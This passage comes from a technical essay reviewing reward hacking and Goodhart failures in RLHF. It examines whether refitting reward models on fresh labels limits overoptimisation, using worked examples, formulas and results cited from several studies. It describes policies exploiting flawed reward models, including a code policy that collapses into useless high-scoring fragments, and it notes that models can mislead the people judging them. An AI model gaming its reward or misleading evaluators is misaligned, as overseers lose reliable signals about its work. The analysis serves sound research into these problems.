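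They also give a weak answer to the obvious objection that a single reward model could score everything an agent did without anybody listing the qualities. They reply that one score amounts to one dimension of evaluation. But in their own sycophancy example, a single reward model weighs both accuracy and satisfaction, and a single score with the right weight on every quality would lead to the best split. Coverage depends on what labellers notice and what the reward model learns from them, however many numbers it returns.

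### When optimisation can hurt at all

A proxy can be dangerous even if it doesn't omit any quality entirely. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked how accurate a proxy must be to ensure that raising its score never lowers the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Whether such a pair exists depends on which policies the system could adopt.

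The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the room it omits is worth no more than either room it counts.

This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second. A policy can now give up a little on a measured room to gain a lot on an unmeasured one, but such a policy will always score lower on the proxy.

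Theorem 1 generalises this. If the available policies include some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities, an unhackable proxy either scores all the policies equally, which makes it useless, or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem from a more general result and gives a geometric reason for it. Unless the proxy and the true reward increase in the same direction everywhere, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues also prove that looking only at policies that come close to the best score doesn't help.

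Useful unhackable proxies exist when there are only finitely many policies. The 2026 paper corrects the conditions for this result, which fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line. The result might help a developer choosing among a few finished models, but it doesn't cover training, which adjusts a language model's probabilities continuously.

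The theorem implies that re-anchoring normally replaces one hackable proxy with another. Even a very accurate reward model stays hackable unless it gets the whole ranking right. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy separately before release.

### What more feedback does not fix

Both theoretical arguments assume that the human judgements are accurate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys problems with the judgements themselves, as well as with the reward model and the policy. It divides them into tractable problems, which better RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would need something other than RLHF.

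How often to collect fresh labels is on their tractable list. If developers collect labels too often, they waste information, and if they wait too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable. So on this point Casper and colleagues agree with the optimists. Several of their fundamental problems, however, would survive any schedule:

- People judge difficult work badly even with plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, although they had no time limit.
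- A model can mislead the people who judge it, for example by sounding confident when it is wrong.
- One reward function cannot represent people who disagree. In three RLHF projects, labellers agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and standard methods treat the rest as noise, so the majority wins.

The first two are sources of anchor error, which refitting doesn't correct. The third raises the question of whose goal it is.

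Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose response type A is always worth 1. Labellers recognise type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases but overlook its merits in the other 60% and rate it 0. B is worth more on average, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. Collecting ten times as many labels would only give a more precise estimate of that 60%.

Fresh labels can entrench an error. When the labelled responses come from the current policy, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data, and features that it underrates disappear. Labellers then never see the underrated features and can't correct the mistake. Casper and colleagues consider this problem tractable, and a developer could presumably reduce it by adding responses from other sources.

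"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" divides problems into tractable and fundamental ones, but acknowledges that the line between them is soft. For example, it lists as fundamental the problem that a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, yet says better sampling can and should reduce it. Re-anchoring is a form of better sampling, so fresh labels can still help with this problem.

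### How much the argument proves

One can accept most of this and still think re-anchoring is good enough, because the remaining loss may be small. The loss was 5% in the two-quality case, and it would rise only to 29% if the agent cared about nothing but the evaluation, since the neglected quality can't fall below zero. Wang and Huang's model doesn't produce the unlimited losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved possible for a fixed proxy. Wang and Huang also grant that the same effort can improve more than one quality, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence, which reduces the neglect. But a fall to zero could still be serious if the neglected quality is the safety of a power grid.

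Re-anchoring can also add qualities to the evaluation, not just refresh the old ones. Suppose the labellers judge the second quality in round two, and the developer keeps the labels from round one. The new reward model can then cover both qualities, and with equal reward weights the agent splits its effort evenly and reaches 1.414. The back-and-forth in the example happened only because the developer dropped one quality after learning about the other. This reply seems right to me for two qualities, but asking labellers the same narrow question again would not be enough. People would have to notice which qualities are missing, and keep noticing as new tools add more.

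A proof that a proxy can be hacked does not show how often it will be. Skalse and colleagues concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a proxy as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, including policies that training would never reach. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy would undervalue one. In earlier experiments that they cite, optimising deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in only five of nine settings, though that is still far too often to ignore.

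A developer may need only the much weaker guarantee that training doesn't leave the model worse than a trusted reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves something close to this for its method of correcting a reward function with human comparisons. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired proxy is unhackable with respect to only the optimised policy and the reference, meaning that if the optimised policy has the higher proxy score, it cannot have the lower true reward.

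Besides their catastrophe theorem, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there is a proxy with very little information about people's preferences for which optimisation still does better than the best uninformed policy, if the optimisation pressure is low enough. They leave open the question of when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

The pessimists have therefore shown that re-anchoring cannot guarantee a perfect result. How much harm remains is a separate question, and the answer probably varies a lot between the four kinds of Goodhart failure.

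### Four points of disagreement

Garrabrant's original post suggested a different remedy for each kind of failure. He thought regressional failure, the mildest kind, was also the hardest to avoid. He advised picking the option with the highest proxy score anyway and, where possible, finding a proxy that correlates more tightly with the goal. A second proxy with independent errors can then give an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's value.

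For extremal failure, he recommended settling for a score that is high but still within the familiar range. For causal failure, he suggested choosing among existing options instead of intervening to raise the proxy, or first checking that the proxy causes the goal.

He was much less hopeful about adversarial failure and wrote that people understood very little about how to avoid it. Keeping the proxy secret might work against an ordinary adversary but probably not against a superintelligent one. He also suggested choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything of its own, but he stressed that this was not a good plan.

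Periodic refitting is not on his list, although it could supply the tighter proxy he wanted for regressional failure. Whether it helps comes down to a different question for each kind:

- For regressional failure, do fresh labels average the noise away, or does each new reward model bring new noise for optimisation to select?
- For extremal failure, can labels cover new territory as fast as the policy enters it, and does the benefit last as pressure grows?
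- For causal failure, do labels on the policy's own outputs reveal that the proxy has come apart from the goal, or do people reward the same misleading signs again?
- For adversarial failure, can people correct the proxy faster than an agent with its own aims can adapt to the correction?

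## Regressional failure: do fresh judgements remove the effect of noise?

Whether fresh labels average out noise depends mostly on whether raters make different mistakes or the same ones. Mistakes made because one rater is in a hurry and another is in a bad mood will tend to cancel out. But if every rater favours long answers, adding more raters won't remove that bias.

### How selection picks up noise

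Suppose the noise ε in M = G + ε is independent of the goal and both follow normal distributions. Since part of a high score is usually luck, the best guess about the goal is closer to the average μ than the score is:

$$E[G \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(M - \mu).$$

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the goal and the noise have the same variance, it equals one half, so a response that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.5 points above average.

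Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove the matching result for best-of-N. Measure the proxy and the goal in standard deviations from their means, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Each response's goal value then splits into two parts,

$$G = \rho M + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of every score. Selection looks only at the scores, so it has no influence on Z, which averages zero in the winner just as it does in any other response. That leaves

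$$E[G_{\text{winner}}] = \rho \times E[\text{largest of } N \text{ standard normal draws}].$$

The expected largest draw is about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000, and for very large N it grows like √(2 ln N). At any N, selecting on a proxy that has a correlation of 0.7 with the goal therefore gives 70% of the improvement from selecting on the goal itself.

Under these assumptions, more selection keeps widening the gap between proxy and goal, but the goal keeps rising too. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that their model predicts a slower climb, not the eventual decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, so ordinary noise cannot explain that decline.

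Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their simplest illustration, quoted in the online explainer *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero, with unbiased estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation results in 2007. This could matter late in training, because if a well-trained policy gives answers of similar quality to the same prompt, noise will more often determine which answer wins.

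The formula for best-of-N is less reliable when the distributions aren't normal. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, a simple learned model judged short computer programs, and the gold reward came from running them. The model's correlation with the gold reward was about 0.50, but at N = 4,096 it achieved only 32% of what a perfect judge would have. In another test, a language model judged code without running it. Its correlation was only 0.12, yet it achieved 74% at N = 32, which they attribute to the judge ranking the best answers well. But some of the 74% may come from the measure, because it also counts the quality a random pick would have had, and the model writing the code was already good at these problems.

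### What extra raters average out

In an invented example, a developer draws 100 responses whose goal values have mean 0 and variance 1. Each rating adds noise with variance 1, half of it shared by all raters and half specific to each rater. The proxy is the average rating.

| Ratings per response | Correlation with goal | Winner's proxy score | Winner's goal value | Shared error in winner | Independent error in winner |
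|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.71 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four | 0.78 | 3.20 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Perfect proxy | 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 | 0 |

Four raters achieve about 70% of the improvement that an unlimited number could. Beyond four, the developer pays more and more for very little further improvement, and no number of raters can gain the last 0.46 points.

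If the human anchor H is the average judgement of an unlimited pool of raters, then the shared error is anchor error and the independent error is tracking error. Extra raters eliminate the tracking error and reduce the hacking gap from 1.77 to 1.02. The winning response is better overall, but its anchor error grows from 0.89 to 1.02 because selection now acts only on what the raters have in common.

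The developer could also make up for a noisy proxy by drawing more candidates. Reddy M and Karmakar derive the rule that a proxy with correlation ρ needs N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect proxy with N. With one rater, matching a perfect proxy with 100 candidates would therefore take 10,000. They warn that the rule holds only for very large N and overstates the number of candidates needed at practical sizes. Solving the exact formula gives about 3,000 for one rater and 560 for unlimited raters, which is still many more than 100.

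The amount of independent noise in this example is realistic, if a bit optimistic. Two such raters would agree on 77% of random pairs of responses, the top of the range that Casper and colleagues reported. If they agreed on only 63%, the bottom of that range, and the shared error stayed the same, the goal value would be 1.29 with one rater and 1.74 with four. Extra labels therefore help more when raters disagree more, but the ceiling stays at 2.05 and can't be inferred from agreement rates.

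Re-anchoring spreads the ratings over time, so its effect on noise depends on whether the developer keeps the old ones. Suppose each of the 100 responses gets one new rating per round. If the developer keeps every rating, each response has four by round four, and the winner's average goal value reaches 1.97. A developer who discards the old ratings gets a different winner each round, but its average goal value stays at 1.77. Gao and colleagues' calculation that iteration leaves the regressional term unchanged applies to the second case, because it assumes that each new reward model is as noisy as the last.

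In practice, a reward model is rarely trained on several ratings of the same response. It averages over similar responses instead, which works as long as the model can represent what the raters care about. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard division of a trained model's error into three parts: estimation error from limited data, approximation error from the limits of what the model can represent, and optimisation error from imperfect training. More labels directly reduce only estimation error, so some tracking error would remain even with unlimited raters.

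Using different groups of raters can raise the ceiling, because the errors that one group shares may be independent of another group's. If half of the shared error in the example came from one contractor's staff and instructions, averaging over many independently recruited groups would raise the ceiling from 2.05 to 2.24, while going back to the same contractor every week would leave it at 2.05.

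Labels from a language model have the same problem, since asking the same model again mostly repeats its errors. In a training experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, which is better classed as extremal failure, refitting on a model's verdicts helped, but refitting on the results of running the code helped more.

Shared error doesn't always do damage in proportion to its size. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that error and goal are independent. With normal distributions and a goal that varies more than the error, they prove that the expected goal above a high score threshold m approaches

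$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m,$$

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Positive covariance means that raters exaggerate, overrating good responses and underrating bad ones. It lowers the goal value behind any given high score. But exaggeration also makes good responses easier to pick out. With unlimited raters in the example above, a covariance of 0.3 raises the winner's goal value from 2.05 to 2.25, and a covariance of −0.3 lowers it to 1.85. So the ceiling depends on whether the raters' common errors blur the order of the responses, and not just on how large those errors are.

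If the noise is normal and the labels accumulate, re-anchoring reduces regressional failure at every level of pressure. It doesn't remove the failure, and the remaining gap still grows slowly with N.

### Correcting the score without changing the choice

A developer can use new labels either to recalibrate the reward model's scores or to refit the model. Recalibrating means learning how scores translate into quality and correcting them, for instance by halving every score's distance from the average. Refitting means training the reward model again so that it can rank responses differently.

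Recalibration removes the optimiser's curse in that the developer no longer expects too much. But it doesn't improve the result, because best-of-N picks the same response after any correction that preserves the order of the scores. In the one-rater example, the developer now expects 1.77 instead of 3.55 and still gets 1.77.

Reddy M and Karmakar used the results of running code to learn a correction for a language model judge's scores, then applied it to new problems. The average error of the scores fell by about 30%, but the correction preserved their order, so it could not change which responses were chosen. The largest overestimate among 32 candidates rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge had been too harsh on average, so the correction generally raised scores, including those that were already too high.

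The first of two exceptions arises when some scores are noisier than others. Take one response with a score of 3 and noise variance 1, and another with a score of 2.5 and noise variance 0.25, both from a population with mean 0 and variance 1. Shrinking each by its own factor gives 1.5 and 2.0, so the second response ranks higher. Hierarchical Bayesian methods can make this correction because they estimate how much the options really vary and shrink each estimate accordingly. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used such methods, as did the blogger's own paper a year later. A reward model that gives a single number per response discards the information about noise that this correction requires.

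The second exception is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward matters as well as the order. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so the policy stays closer to the starting model. Recalibration then reduces optimisation pressure, but the developer could have done that by raising the penalty, without buying any labels.

Refitting can change the choice if the new labels contain information the old ones didn't. Going from one rating per response to four adds such information, which is why the goal value in the table rises from 1.77 to 1.97.

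### Why the winner needs new judges

The ratings used to pick the winner can't also be used to measure how good it is, because it won partly through errors in its favour in those ratings. An unbiased estimate needs judgements that weren't used to select the winner or fit the reward model.

In the one-rater example, the winner has an average score of 3.55 and an average goal value of 1.77. A new rater who sees only the winner will give it 2.66 on average. This score is free of the old rater's individual error but still contains the error that raters share, so it is 0.89 too high on average. Held-out judgements therefore expose the tracking error but leave the anchor error unchanged. The second reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on the other half of their data was this kind of check and had the same limitation.

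Statistical correction doesn't solve this problem. A developer with several ratings per response can measure how much the raters disagree and shrink the scores accordingly. Here disagreement accounts for a quarter of the variance in individual ratings, so the developer multiplies 3.55 by three quarters and gets 2.66 again. Error that all raters share remains in the score, because it can't be distinguished from quality using ratings alone. Getting from 2.66 to 1.77 takes evidence that doesn't come from raters.

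Held-out judgements also stop being independent once they are used to select a model. If a developer trains ten models, scores them all on the same held-out set and releases the best, the winning score is too high again. Reddy M and Karmakar made a similar mistake when they planned to detect overoptimisation by comparing the gold reward at the highest pressure with the best value at any of 13 levels of pressure. They realised afterwards that the best of 13 noisy measurements will usually beat the last one even if the true curve never falls. They declared the test invalid, and a sounder comparison showed that the gold reward was still rising.

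### When errors have heavy tails

With normally distributed noise, very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. With heavy-tailed noise, a single enormous error can determine which option scores highest.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens to the goal as selection on the proxy gets stricter, mostly assuming that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. With normal distributions, the goal keeps improving, although the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates falls very slowly towards zero. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal rises and then levels off. Beyond a certain point, higher scores carry no further information about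 the goal, so stricter selection neither improves nor worsens it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law.

Under the strong law, selection does harm. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the goal first rises as selection gets stronger, then falls back to its level without selection. It falls because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which a mediocre response is about as likely to have as a good one. The outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy remains excellent even under extreme selection.

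They suggest a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal, a developer shouldn't select more strictly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. This seems too cautious as a general rule. In their example where both goal and error follow power laws, harm began only when selection reached roughly one candidate in four million.

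In an invented example of re-anchoring, the reward model scores most responses perfectly, but a few trigger a glitch that adds a huge error to their scores. The size of this error varies so much that quality has almost no influence on which glitched response scores highest. Whenever the candidates include a glitched response, the winner is effectively a random response, with an average goal value of 0. In the table, fresh labels let the developer fix nine out of ten glitches.

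| Candidates | Winner's goal value, glitches in 1% of responses | Winner's goal value, glitches in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 30 | 1.51 | 1.98 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 0.14 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The refit helps a lot with 100 candidates but doesn't help with 10,000. It makes the glitches rarer but doesn't change what happens once one is selected, so when the error is heavy-tailed, re-anchoring only delays the failure.

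Fresh labels may also miss the largest reward errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has a heavy tail under the starting model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to that model in KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from error rather than real quality, such a policy may be no more useful than the starting model. Suppose one in a billion of the starting model's responses has an error of at least 1,000 points. A policy that produces such responses one time in a thousand gains at least a point of average reward but moves only about 0.013 nats from the starting model, so the usual penalty for moving away is very small. A sample of 1,000 on-policy labels has a 63% chance of including at least one of these responses. If the policy instead relies on an error of a million points, it needs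 to produce that error only one time in a million, and the chance drops to 0.1%.

It isn't clear that real reward models behave like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text from a chat model but were harder to interpret on random text. The smaller model's scores on random text also looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used their best result 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the starting model and gained only about 0.02 points of reward. These results are fairly reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

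Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, the goal can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are not independent, and they show that a little dependence is enough. In their example, the goal is standard normal and the proxy is correct on average for every response. The proxy has normal noise with variance 4 for responses within one standard deviation of the average, and is exact for the rest. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the noisy, middling responses, so under enough selection the expected goal value returns to zero.

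Selection can do even more harm when errors depend on the quality of the response. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors have the heaviest tails for the worst responses, and the expected goal falls without limit as selection increases, even though the average error is zero at every level of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where large errors go with low goal values, and there a lighter tail makes the goal fall *faster*. So making large errors rarer may not help if the remaining ones still favour bad responses. Both cases are constructed rather than measured, but they suggest that a developer should check where the reward model is noisy as well as how noisy it is on average.

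Maier and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from this mathematics. They argue that the strong law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. I find the second claim more convincing. The tests on real reward models don't show the heavy tails that would make catastrophe the default, and the dependent cases could go either way. But the breaking point does seem impossible to predict from the proxy alone. Regular held-out judgements can show that the goal has started to fall, but only after the fact and only if the judges notice.

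How a developer combines ratings can matter more than how many there are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that averaging several independent measures makes the typical error smaller but leaves the error's tail as heavy as the heaviest among the measures. With five measures that each glitch independently 1% of the time, a glitch affects the average for 4.9% of responses, at a fifth of its original size. The median goes wrong only when at least three measures glitch together, about once in 100,000 responses. But five reward models trained on the same labels would probably share many of their glitches, so the median would offer much less protection.

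Another option is to cap the reward, which Kwa and colleagues say prevents their catastrophic result. It works because a rare response can no longer get enough reward to make up for its rarity. Capping does little for best-of-N, where a glitch with a capped reward still ties with or beats nearly every honest response. It can also remove information that people want the system to have. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses have heavy tails. With a capped reward, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

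## Extremal failure: when optimisation reaches new territory

Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal failure for the fall in gold reward they measured, since ordinary noise can't explain it. In extremal failure, the policy moves beyond the kinds of response that the reward model was trained on.

Re-anchoring should help more here than with noise, because labels on the policy's current responses supply data where the reward model has none. The benefit depends on how far the policy moves between refits and whether anything changes abruptly along the way.

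### A model that is too simple, or a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two subtypes, which the forum post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls "Model Insufficiency" and "Change in Regime".

Model insufficiency occurs when a proxy is based on a simplified version of its relation to the goal, which fits well enough where there are data but fails elsewhere. For example, a reward model trained on short answers might learn that longer is better and then overrate very long ones.

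In a change of regime, the relation between the proxy and the goal changes past some point. For example, Marklund and colleagues' power-grid agent might loosen the safety thresholds a little every week and get fewer outages and no damage, until one week the load exceeds what a transformer can carry and the grid fails.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because a system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up. That fits the power grid example better than the long answers, where the problem builds gradually.

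On-policy labels address model insufficiency directly, because the proxy's error usually starts small and grows as the policy moves away from the data. Labels on the latest responses catch the error early, and a refit can correct it. But labels collected before a change of regime reveal no error, so refitting on them changes nothing. The developer gets the labels that would help only after the policy has crossed the threshold into the new regime.

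In practice the two subtypes overlap. A developer who checks once a week cannot tell a curve that bends sharply over two days from a threshold.

### A hill with its peak at 10

In an invented example, x is how far the policy has moved from the starting model in one direction, such as giving more detail. The goal is

$$G = x - \frac{x^2}{20},$$

which rises to 5 at x = 10, returns to 0 at x = 20 and then goes negative. The developer can't see this curve. Labellers compare slightly more detailed and slightly less detailed versions of the current responses, which tells the reward model the local slope, 1 − x/10. The reward model then assumes that this slope continues in a straight line for ever.

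At the start the slope is 1, so the policy adds detail. If the developer never refits, the policy keeps adding detail past the peak. At x = 24, the proxy score is 24 and the goal is −4.8.

The table shows what happens if the developer refits the proxy at regular distances. Each refit makes the proxy match the goal again, and the last column gives the proxy's largest overstatement of the goal before the next refit.

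| Refit every | Position at successive refits | Goal at the positions where it ends up | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (up to x = 24) | none | −4.8 | 28.8 |
| 8 units | 0, 8, 16, 8, 16, … | 4.8 and 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 units | 0, 4, 8, 12, 8, 12, … | 4.8 and 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 units | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

The overstatement grows with the square of the distance between refits, so refitting twice as often cuts it to a quarter. With 4-unit steps the policy never settles, because the slope is 0.2 at x = 8 and −0.2 at x = 12, and each refit sends it back across the peak. It still stays close to the best value. (The 2-unit steps end exactly at the peak only because 10 is a multiple of 2. Steps of 3 would swing between 9 and 12.)

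Old labels can help or hurt, depending on what the reward model can represent. After three 4-unit steps, the developer has measured slopes of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. A reward model that can represent a curve will fit all four and locate the peak at 10. One that can represent only a straight line will average them to 0.4 and send the policy further past the peak, so it would do better with the newest label alone. Re-anchoring keeps the policy close enough to fresh data that an overly simple model does little harm, but it doesn't fix the model.

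### What the scaling formulas predicted

In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted two formulas to the gold reward R. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

α is roughly how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β is how quickly that benefit wears off. The hill in the example is the best-of-N formula with α = 1 and β = 1/20. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness outside the training data.

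They then worked out what iteration should do under reinforcement learning. If the policy covers the total distance d in k equal rounds, with a refit before each, the gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

At any fixed distance, refitting adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. The formula also implies that the peak occurs at k times the distance and is k times as high. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.8 after about 20 nats, while four rounds peak at 7.2 after about 320 nats. Under this formula, re-anchoring reduces the failure at every distance, but gold reward still peaks eventually.

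This is almost certainly too optimistic, because keeping α and β the same in every round means each round starts with as much to gain as the first. But on the hill, the slope has already fallen to 0.2 at x = 8, and no number of refits can raise the goal above 5. Gao and colleagues said the result could hold only up to some number of rounds, and left testing this to later work.

### Four rounds of refitting

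Wolf and colleagues ran that test. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each round included 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and every 300 steps the team scored the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not seen in training. They repeated nearly every version with eight random seeds.

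In the first round, the gold reward collapsed at high KL, falling below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL in every version that reset the policy to the starting model.

The team compared three ways of using the labels: keep only those from the newest round, draw an equally large sample from all rounds, or pool everything. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But the version with only the newest labels is more informative about re-anchoring. Its reward model avoided the collapse with no more labels than the first round's had, so fresh labels helped even without an increase in their number. The extra benefit of pooling could come from having up to four times as many labels, which is how Wolf and colleagues explain it.

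Improvements flattened out after three rounds, well short of the k-fold gain in Gao and colleagues' formula. Slight overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every version.

Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, so the team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In each round, the two distributions first moved closer together, then separated again at high KL. They separated fastest in the first round, so later rounds had less mismatch at the same KL.

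The choice of starting policy made a large difference. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had also lost much of their variety, which gave later training little to learn from. A version that also sampled its labels from all rounds, but reset the policy each time, improved in every round.

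A compromise was to start each round from an average of the previous round's initial and final policy parameters. Performance improved steadily and was better with larger reward models, but the seeds with the worst overoptimisation did not recover, and average performance remained below that of a full reset.

The researchers also combined the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or taking the lowest score. With the 70-million-parameter models, none of these methods matched pooling the labels. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to it by the fourth round.

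There is also a theoretical reason why repeated refitting might never settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if a developer who optimises against it, labels the results and refits gets the same reward model back. A theorem about predictions that change what they predict guarantees steady progress towards a stable model, but only if small changes to the reward model cause small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition. The 4-unit policy on the hill also breaks it, because a change in slope from slightly positive to slightly negative completely reverses the policy's direction.

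These results all come from small models, and the labels contained no anchor error. The policy's small size is probably the lesser concern, because Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL.

### A frozen reward model against a refitted one

Reddy M and Karmakar compared frozen and refitted reward models during reinforcement learning on code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve short Python problems from a public benchmark. The gold reward came from running each program against its tests. The reward model was a deliberately simple linear model that scored code on surface features and syntax. They first fitted it to the results of running 1,600 programs that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning.

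The experiment had four training runs of 400 steps each. One kept the reward model frozen. Another refitted it every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the programs the policy had just written. A third refitted it on the same schedule with the same number of labels, but an AI judge supplied them without running the code. The last used no reward model and rewarded the policy for actual test results. The final figures in the table are averages over the last 25 steps.

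| Reward signal | Final proxy score | Final gold reward | Hacking gap | Best gold reward during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.552 | 0.617 |
| Refitted on an AI judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.241 | 0.635 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.131 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0 | 0.687 |

With the frozen reward model, the policy ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens, which the reward model scored higher than anything else in the table. When the reward model was refitted on test results, the gold reward was about six times higher, at 86% of what the policy achieved with full testing.

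The AI judge's labels gave a smaller improvement. They differed from the test results by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each refit pulled the reward model towards a second flawed proxy. They still recovered much of what the frozen run lost, which suggests that fresh but imperfect labels are much better than none.

The experiment has several weaknesses:

- It is a single run of each kind.
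- The "fresh" labels were test results, not human judgements. People would be slower and might miss errors that a test catches.
- The refitted reward models had more labels as well as newer ones, and no run controlled for the difference.
- The collapse from 0.617 to 0.063 looks slightly worse than it was, since 0.617 is the best of many noisy averages. Even the run with full testing ended well below its own best.

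Reddy M and Karmakar had also hoped that the reward model's error on fresh labels would let developers detect a wide hacking gap. The refits repaired the reward model, but this error had almost no relation to the size of the gap. Across 15 refits, the rank correlation between them was 0.06, below the preset minimum of 0.5 for success.

The frozen run collapsed when the policy was only 1.35 nats from its starting point, while Wolf and colleagues' first round went wrong at around 200. A safe KL distance in one set-up is therefore no guide to a safe distance in another.

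### Which responses to label

In theory, a label on the policy's current output should be worth more than a label on a random output. Reddy M and Karmakar tested this with short artificial programs. They had a learned judge pick programs at many levels of pressure and compared the gold reward of its picks with that of a perfect judge's picks. A perfect judge scores 1 on this measure.

In the smaller test, 150 labels on programs the judge had picked gave a score of 0.617, while 1,500 labels on random programs gave 0.595. In a larger test with about 10 billion possible programs, 300 labels on the judge's picks beat 3,000 random ones. Labelling the programs about which the judge was most uncertain, a common way to save labels, did hardly any better than labelling at random. The advantage seems to come from labelling what optimisation selects, not just from choosing cleverly which programs to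 label.

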